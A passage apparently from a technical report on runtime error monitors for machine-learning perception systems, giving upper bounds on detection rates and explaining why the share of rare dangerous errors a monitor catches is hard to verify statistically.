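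| Depth in mirror regions, camera movement | At most 86% |
| Brain-scan outlines, ensemble entropy | At most 92% |

The true shares at a 1% false-alarm rate are probably much lower, because the measured false-alarm rates were 13 to 70 times higher. The knowledge-guided monitor's result for missed people is a lower limit, so it doesn't provide an upper limit at 1%.

Dangerous errors are so rare that the share a monitor catches is much harder to measure than its false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently, three hours of driving without one is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once an hour. But if a monitor caught all ten dangerous errors in a test, we could conclude with the same confidence only that it catches more than about 74% of them. To conclude that it catches more than 99%, we would need 299 independent dangerous errors, and the monitor would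 have to raise an alarm in time for every one.
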